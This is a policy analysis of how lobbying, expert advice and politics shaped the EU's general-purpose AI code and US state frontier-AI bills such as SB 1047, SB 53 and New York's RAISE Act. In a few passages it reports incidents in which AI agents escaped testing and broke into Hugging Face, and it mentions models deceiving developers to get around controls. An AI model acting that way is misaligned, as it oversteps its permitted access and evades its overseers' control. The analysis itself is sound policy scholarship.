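Safety experts got much of what they wanted into the code. Companies must assess their most capable models for a fixed list of dangers that includes cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They must also produce a safety framework and a report on each model. The third draft, from March 2025, also covered outside evaluators, incident reporting and channels for whistleblowers, according to a summary by the industry association techUK (2025).

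Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies and became a standard way to comply with a law. A company that signs the code can still rewrite its framework, but it must send the new version to a regulator.

Industry got other things out. The table shows how four provisions developed.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Companies must assess it | On an optional list | Still off the fixed list, but companies must consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks |
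| Copyright in datasets bought from others | Companies must check it with due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | No separate measure |
| Key performance indicators for safety work | Included | Removed | Not restored |
| Outside evaluators | Included | Included | Included, with exceptions |

Google and Microsoft had both asked the drafters to make discrimination an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. This is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but it doesn't prove that they caused the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code*, the drafters said that companies building products with a general-purpose model should answer for human rights violations, because the model has many uses that its developer never sees. The digital rights group CDT blamed a narrow reading of the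 law. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters were counting a risk as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities caused it, although the AI Act itself gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples.

That reading suited people worried about catastrophe, because loss of control depends on advanced capabilities, but not groups worried about biased models, since even a fairly weak model can discriminate. Safety experts and rights groups both wanted a strong code, but a company could satisfy one while neglecting the other's concerns.

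The final code partly restored fundamental rights, and public objections may have helped the rights groups achieve this. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament protested that assessing several systemic risks had suddenly become voluntary, and that Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks. The drafters' notes from that spring, if published, could show whether the protests were the reason for the change.

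The drafters removed the performance indicators to give companies more flexibility in meeting the code's safety aims, according to a legal summary by LexisNexis. This might have been a concession to industry or a sensible response to the difficulty of measuring safety, since there is not yet an agreed numerical measure of how safe a frontier model is.

### Signatures as leverage

Companies could influence the code without making a technical argument, because the Commission wanted them to sign it. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society both wanted a strict code. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), they argued that some officials measured the code's success by whether companies signed it, so companies could threaten not to. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text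 was final.

The US government also put pressure on the Commission through its mission to the EU, which wrote to oppose the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission could threaten in turn to give the code general validity in the EU, which the AI Act allows whether or not a particular company signs. That would need the support of enough member states, and several European industries were then asking for a pause in the whole law.

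Most large developers eventually signed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way of showing that it complies with the duties that chapter covers. xAI's choice suggests that it found the safety rules easier to accept than the copyright rules. Similarly, an anonymous non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but not nearly as hard as they had resisted the measures on copyright.

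We should expect this pattern if companies judge a rule by how much it burdens them. Leading developers already had safety frameworks and invited some outside testers, so the safety chapter extended what they were already doing. Strict copyright rules could have affected the data their products depend on. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommended the final code to companies as "aligned with their needs" in a statement quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

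Companies that signed also have a say in how the Commission applies the code. Most have joined a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to interpret the code, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It says it can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

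A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. If its managers see a 5% chance of that fine, the expected loss is €45 million, so a €40 million precaution that prevents it is worth paying for. If they see a 1% chance, the expected loss is €9 million, and taking the risk is cheaper. So the code's influence on a reluctant company depends on whether its managers expect the AI Office to use its powers.

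They might doubt it because the office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported the size of the unit that evaluates advanced models, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave a similar figure for all the office's AI safety staff. The office also prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, called its supervision before August very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

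The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported two days later that more than 30 companies had received them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The code's safety chapter covers all these subjects, so the drafters' work had given the regulator its questions within about a year. The office sent separate requests to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

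Cooperation may have spared some developers a formal request. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send one to every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the harder test. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers say the AI Act does not cover these cases, because it exempts research and the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model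 leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

If the courts reject that view, the Commission will have much less power over accidents that happen before a product goes on sale. Experts can't fix that by improving the code, because the exemption is in the law itself.

In early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a fine could lead to a trade dispute. But if the Commission finds a clear breach and then settles for another dialogue, companies will have reason to doubt that it will impose the 3% fine.

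### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave a general explanation of why business tends to win on technical rules. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The subject had low salience, meaning voters and the press paid it little attention. Politicians had few votes to gain by learning about it, so they relied on company managers, who knew it well. Managers also cared about takeovers year after year, while a journalist or minister might look at them only once.

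When an issue gets more public attention, politicians can lose votes by siding with business, and business expertise has less influence. Culpepper's contrasting example was executive pay, which angered voters.

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI partly followed this pattern. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) used official documents to show that large technology companies had tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the subject became too prominent to leave out. Legislators included it in December 2023 but left most of the detail to the code. Fewer people followed the drafting, and companies regained some of what they had lost.

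Culpepper's account doesn't explain the safety chapter as easily, because hardly any voters followed that chapter either. One possible explanation is that business had no monopoly on expertise, since independent scientists wrote the text and some of them knew as much about dangerous capabilities as the companies' lobbyists did. Another is that the chapter put little burden on the companies. A rule that independent experts wrote, that no company already followed, and that survived serious lobbying would support the first explanation.

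If influence does depend on independent expertise, low public attention can help safety advocates too. A few specialists who follow a working group for years may change a rule that a large protest would never affect. But they have to stay involved for as long as the companies do. Corporate Europe Observatory found that many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole drafting process.

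### Evidence of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. To show capture, a critic needs evidence that industry had unusual influence, that a rule changed as a result, and that the public was worse off. Most studies of AI policy look only at influence.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had 10. The count shows who met officials, but not what they said or whether they persuaded anyone. An official may also meet a company to question it, and "industry" includes firms that disagree with Google. Still, a company with 10 meetings has many more chances to correct an official's draft than a charity with one.

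Companies also spend much more. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a research group critical of corporate power. The figure covers all technology policy, so we can't tell how much was spent on AI rules.

Standards committees receive less attention than the Commission, but their work may matter as much. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. Committees of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards for these rules. Once the Commission accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. *Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) found that 55% of the main AI committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.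 Members usually need an employer willing to pay for years of meetings, which favours large companies even if nobody tries to exclude others. But committees also need engineers who know the products, so a committee without companies might write standards that don't work.

The standards were late, and the Commission cited this as a reason to delay the high-risk rules. A later law postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies covered by the rules gained more than a year, whether or not their employees had slowed the committees' work.

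For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy in the United States. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss) most often, in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the influence of company money and access on academic research in 10, and control over information in 9.

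Wei and his colleagues were looking for regulatory capture, and 17 interviews cannot show how common it is. Their results are most useful as a list of possible routes to capture that researchers could test. Several of these routes don't require dishonesty. For example, officials who talk only to people at AI companies may come to share their sense of which rules are reasonable.

The EU code offers stronger evidence, because we can compare what companies asked for with what changed. Industry had unusual access, and several provisions changed in the way it wanted. It is harder to tell whether the public was worse off. Someone who mainly fears discrimination has reason to think so, while someone who mainly fears catastrophe may consider the code a good compromise.

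### How much evidence a rule needs

Companies often oppose a technical rule by saying there isn't enough evidence for it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft measures overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous. Such an objection may be correct, but it may also be a way to delay a rule indefinitely, because the companies hold much of the evidence that would settle it.

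Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), mostly academics who study AI, argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding should guide the rules and that the rules should help produce more of it. They recommend that governments encourage tests before release, require more openness from companies, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

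Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are academics who favour stronger regulation of advanced AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they agree that evidence is indispensable but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. A high standard of proof leads regulators to neglect dangers that are hard to study in advance. Tobacco companies called for more research to delay regulation in the 1960s, and fossil fuel companies later did the same. The history of leaded petrol also supports the warning.

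An example shows where the two groups differ. Suppose a safety rule would cost companies €50 million a year and would prevent €1 billion of harm a year if a suspected danger is real, but nothing if it isn't. At a 10% probability that the danger is real, the rule prevents €100 million of harm a year on average and is worth its cost. A regulator who waited until the danger was more likely real than not would lose an average of €50 million for each year of waiting, which is the mistake that Casper and his co-authors fear. But at a 3% probability, the rule prevents only €30 million of harm a year on average, so a regulator who acted on a vague suspicion would waste money.

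Now suppose that a reporting rule costing €5 million would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. The regulator could then adopt the safety rule only if it was needed. Even if the chance of real danger is only 3%, the reporting rule would be worth an average of €28.5 million in every later year, which is 3% of the €950 million a year that the safety rule would gain if the danger is real. Both groups should want the reporting rule, and in practice they do. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks, which overlap heavily with the proposals of Bommasani and colleagues.

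They can still disagree about what to do in the meantime. If the probability is 10%, Casper's argument supports adopting the safety rule at once and dropping it if the reports are reassuring. Someone who worries more about bad rules becoming permanent will prefer to wait, particularly if repeal is difficult. The two sides might also disagree about whether the probability is 10% or 3%, and the reports that would settle this don't exist yet.

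Reporting rules work only if somebody independent can read the reports. A regulator with the legal right to see what Anthropic removed from METR's November report, for example, could at least check whether the published conclusions were fair.

### The government AI institutes

Governments have tried to build that kind of independent expertise themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model to a taskforce that the UK announced in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the United States announced its own, and Japan followed in February 2024. The paper notes critics' concern that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

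The American institute soon lost much of its political support. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and voluntary agreements with companies. The department also gave the centre, which had been set up to provide technical input, the political task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

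The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute would keep working on cyberattacks, weapons and crime, but would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the American one, and most of the technical work continued.

| Body | Early resources | Power over developers | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million and dozens of researchers | None | New name and a narrower remit, February 2025 |
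| US institute | $10 million and about a dozen staff | None | New name and remit, June 2025 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Fines, access to models, withdrawal from the market | Enforcement powers from August 2026, with the high-risk rules postponed |

In both countries, technical capacity outlasted the politicians who created it, but only for work their successors valued. Testing whether a model can help a hacker appealed to quite different governments, and the American centre went on to find flaws that OpenAI fixed. The compulsory reporting disappeared, and so did the British work on bias. Advocates who want an institute to study loss of control may therefore need to explain why it is a security problem. That may help protect the work, but the institute could then have to neglect dangers that don't look like threats from criminals or foreign states.

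The European office's duties are set by law, so a new Commission president could not abolish them alone. Changing them requires a vote by the European Parliament and the member states. They have already voted to delay the high-risk rules, but the duties of the largest developers took effect on time. A law protects a regulator more than an executive order does, though the regulator can still lose influence if its political superiors discourage it from using its powers.

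At the end of 2026, the British institute and the American centre were still testing frontier models but could not stop a release. Bills in Congress would give the American centre more secure funding. That year, the US government used export controls, which the centre does not administer, to keep Anthropic's models out of use. The centre's experts could tell officials what a model could do, but people who answered to the president decided whether to act.

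## Similar state laws under different political conditions

Several US states have considered bills on frontier AI developers. The bills share much of their technical content, including the cut-off for which models they cover, but some became law and others failed. This makes them a rough natural experiment, because if nearly the same text succeeds in one state and fails in another, politics probably accounts for part of the difference.

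There are only a few cases, though, and some of the bills require much more of companies than others. The bills also influenced one another, since New York's governor took most of her text from California's law. A developer may support a bill because evidence has persuaded it, or only because the bill requires little.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (final version) | HB 286, Utah |
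|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Safety protocol, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, register with a state office | Publish safety and child protection plans, protect whistleblowers |
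| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| **Expert input** | Backing from leading AI scientists | Report by the governor's expert group | Indirect, through SB 53's text | Indirect at most, through a threshold and deadline that match SB 53's |
| **Main supporters** | AI safety groups, Economic Security California Action | AI safety groups, unions, Anthropic | The bill's sponsors and both houses of the legislature | A state House committee, without dissent |
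| **Main opponents** | California Chamber of Commerce, much of Silicon Valley | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress | Technology and venture capital firms, according to a sponsor | The White House |
| **Outcome** | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025, and amended, March 2026 | Died in the state Senate, 2026 |

The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the number of calculations that computers perform while training a model. Only the most expensive models reach it.

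### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) to prevent "critical harms," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have approved any change to the definition of a covered model.

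The bill would also have let the state seek penalties from developers whose violations injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. The state could also have sued for damages, so developers would have paid for more of any harm they caused.

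SB 1047 had support from both experts and legislators before Governor Newsom vetoed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, backed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Senate passed an early version 32–1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and both houses passed the final version in August 2024.

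Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the advocates' case, agreeing that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that drew on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

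Business groups gave a different reason for opposing the bill. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and threatened California's place as a global hub. Newsom also began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. We can't tell from the message how much each concern influenced him, but his later decisions give some evidence.

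### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to help the state (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June.

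*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", in which developers publish how they handle risks and independent reviewers check their claims. It called for whistleblower protections, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It argued for independent checks partly by citing the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally.

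The report also noted that, since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning level for help with serious cyberattacks. Much of this evidence came from tests the companies had chosen to publish, which helped make the case for requiring disclosure.

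Wiener then used the report as a basis for SB 53. The bill requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

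The same governor rejected one bill and accepted another by the same legislator on the same subject. Better evidence, weaker duties and stronger support could each explain the different outcome.

### Better evidence

The timing is consistent with expert evidence having influenced the law. Newsom asked for an expert analysis, received one, and then signed a bill that took ideas from it. For example, SB 53's incident system combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the experts had recommended.

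SB 53 does not fix the faults Newsom found in SB 1047. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it focuses even more on the largest developers. Its requirements do not depend on whether someone uses a model in a high-risk setting. A company that spent $1 billion training a model but earned only $50 million a year would not need a safety framework, though it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and languages.

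The experts' report had advised against this kind of threshold, cautioning that a test based on company size could miss small developers with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Business groups that wanted SB 53 changed quoted this passage to legislators. Newsom could reply that a crude threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure. That is reasonable, but it implies that he accepted the threshold because the law's duties were lighter, not because of new evidence about thresholds.

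The evidence had also become more alarming while the proposed duties became lighter. Newsom had already accepted in 2024 that the danger justified action, so he probably did not need a virology test to persuade him. The report may have influenced him more by recommending disclosure as a way to regulate under uncertainty. It also gave him political cover, because he could say he was following the experts he had chosen. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented the report as the product of his own effort to develop workable guardrails.

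### Weaker duties

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. It has no ban on risky releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audits. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company that cared only about fines would not spend more than that to avoid a violation.

Legislators made many of the cuts shortly before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had already voted 10 to 0 for a version that included independent audits from 2030. It said the later amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. They removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a danger is not covered. The experts had recommended both third-party evaluation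 and protection for the people who do it.

This is the best evidence for the explanation based on weaker duties. Advocates got what the report recommended when companies could accept it, and lost some of it when companies objected. If the experts' advice had decided the content, audits would have been more likely to be included than a revenue threshold the experts had warned against.

One of the cuts may have mattered in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability and injured nobody, so whether the company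 had to report the attack is open to dispute. SB 1047 would have counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The attack would have fitted that definition more easily, and OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes their published claims more credible than claims with no legal consequences. A developer also breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law of this kind would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026.

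### Stronger support

More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions, the children's group Common Sense Media and the University of California, as well as AI safety groups. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic also supported it, so Newsom could cite the company's support in response to the claim that the law would drive AI companies out of the state.

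General public approval is a less likely cause of the reversal, because advocates already claimed to have it in 2024. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had overruled the public. People may tell a pollster that they favour a bill without caring enough to vote against the governor who vetoes it.

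Opposition also softened. CalChamber, which had welcomed the veto of SB 1047, told legislators that recent amendments had improved SB 53, though it would still oppose the bill unless they amended it further. It objected to the $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

Companies became more supportive as the bill's requirements became lighter, so the effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and wrote that the new requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If SB 53 had kept the release ban and the audits, Anthropic might not have endorsed it.

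Anthropic also argued for requiring even familiar practices by law, because without SB 53 developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In the race game, a company gains from a rule that stops its rivals from doing less on safety than it does, so Anthropic's support for the bill could be both self-interested and good for safety.

Weaker duties explain more of the reversal than better evidence does, and they probably led to some of the support. A strict bill that reached a governor after the expert report would help test this, and New York's legislature had passed one.

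### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, the same month the California experts published their final report. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat like Newsom, had until December to decide whether to sign it. By then she could read the expert report and see how California had used it.

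Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, but legislators thought it too weak to accept. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. The two sides eventually reached such an agreement.

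| | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53, the model for Hochul's proposal | RAISE Act after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers with the main duties** | Those spending over $100 million on computing | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| **Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
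| **Maximum fine, first and later violations** | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million, $3 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the release ban perhaps the most significant change. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, also lost the threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered companies with high investment but little revenue, including some in China.

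They also won back provisions other than the deadline. A company must report an incident once it reasonably believes that one has occurred. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the office can write further rules, and large developers must pay its running costs. The office could therefore require more of companies later without a new law, if its political superiors allow it. California's law gives no agency such broad power to make rules. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

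Hochul gave a technical reason for rewriting the bill, writing in her memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism has some force, because there is no agreed test for when a model's risk becomes unreasonable, and a company could not be sure what the ban prohibited. But drafters can often fix vagueness by adding detail, perhaps by naming the tests a model must pass. Hochul instead removed the ban, and she also cut the fines, which were already specific.

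Gounardes blamed lobbying, though he has an obvious interest in that account. He said the sponsors had fought back against "tech and venture capital trying to literally write their own AI safety laws". Hochul may also have wanted to spare companies two different sets of rules, since Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had offered his law as a blueprint for other states. Either way, the release ban was dropped despite a year of worse news about AI capabilities and a report by respected experts.

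The sponsors' gains are better evidence of leverage. Hochul needed their agreement to change a bill that both houses had passed, so they could bargain. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047. With a procedure like New York's, he and Wiener might have agreed on a weaker version in 2024, a year before SB 53.

### Utah's HB 286

HB 286 was similar to SB 53, but it came from a Republican in a state where Republicans control the legislature. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a state representative who had worked in sales at Google, kept SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its revenue threshold and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. He added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue.

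A House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill did not pass the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the administration helped to stop it, though a vote count from before the letter would show more clearly whether it had been likely to pass. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, later unseated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary.

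The word "unfixable" suggests that the strictness of the duties was not the main problem. Business groups in California had listed the changes they wanted in SB 53, and legislators had amended the bill to address opponents' concerns. The White House apparently did not offer to negotiate changes with Fiefia. It may have disliked his additions, but President Trump had already ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in general, so a better technical draft would probably not have helped.

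Hochul faced pressure from the same administration but still signed New York's law, only eight days after Trump's order, as Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026) note in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*. She used his opposition to promote the law, writing that the federal government did not care about protecting people from the harms of AI but that she did. A public quarrel with Trump can help a Democratic governor, but it is much riskier for a Republican legislative leader in Utah.

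With one state on each side, we cannot be sure party made the difference. The timing also differed, since the White House sent its letter while Utah's bill was still in the legislature, but New York's had passed months before Trump's order. A Republican state that enacted a similar law despite a similar letter would show that White House opposition is not decisive. If a Democratic state dropped a similar bill after such a letter, party would look less important.

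### Colorado's retreat

Colorado also had a Democratic governor, but it weakened an AI law it had already passed. The 2024 AI Act gave developers, and businesses that used AI for important decisions, a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It was not about frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over it.

On 14 May 2026, before a court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's law that mainly requires companies to give notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

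The lawsuits may have persuaded legislators to back down before they lost in court. But the original law also covered businesses that only used AI, so it probably had more opponents inside the state than a law covering only a few frontier developers would. If drafts from before the lawsuits already contained the notice-based approach, local opposition is the more likely explanation.

Colorado's experience matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they could face similar lawsuits under Trump's order. Both laws place lighter duties on fewer companies than Colorado's law does, so a state would gain less by conceding. Advocates who win a strict law may have to defend it for years, which takes continuing political support even if experts drafted it well.

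### What company support can mean

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI systems, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A company might support such bills because evidence has convinced it that developers need independent checks. It might also want a certificate that reassures customers, or expect to have some choice over who inspects it.

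A company's endorsement of a bill is more informative when the bill would burden the company. If a developer supports a duty it doesn't yet meet, or keeps supporting a bill after legislators make it stricter, it is more plausible that the developer was persuaded. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 does not meet this standard, because the company said it already followed the practices in the bill. The letter could still be sincere, but legislators could not tell from it whether Anthropic would accept a rule that slowed it down.

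Illinois's SB 315 is a harder test because it requires outside audits, which California had removed from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. But audits may have become easier for companies to accept since then. By the end of September 2026, six companies had promised the White House that they would use an outside auditor. A company that opposed audits in California in 2025 and accepted them in Illinois a year later might have learned from the summer's break-ins, or it might have seen that the law now required something it had already promised. Legislators could find out which explanation is right by proposing audits that don't let the company choose the auditor or redact the report.

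### Whether SB 1047 was worth the fight

Some people who worry about AI think advocates should have avoided the battle over SB 1047. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Leicht advised advocates not to prepare for another such battle. He argued that officials had welcomed safety experts in 2023 as neutral guides to a new technology. After SB 1047, he wrote, anyone could look up which side an expert had taken, and some politicians dismissed everything an expert said for that reason alone. He also thought advocates would get the blame for the flaws of every state law they supported, while most such laws would hardly affect what developers did.

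Leicht's point about neutrality is plausible. Newsom's experts stated that their report did not argue for or against any legislation, and both Anthropic and the business groups quoted the report in their letters on SB 53. Opponents could more easily have dismissed a report by SB 1047's best-known supporters. Leicht also expected that safety measures could pass without much public attention only if they were cheap, and SB 53 was cheap for the companies it covered.

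His claim that state laws matter little is weaker for California than for most states, because so many leading developers are based there. SB 1047 may also have achieved something even though it failed. Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the dangers, and when he vetoed it, he publicly committed to finding a better approach. If advocates had waited for a bill that no company opposed, he would have had less reason to commission the expert report they based SB 53 on.

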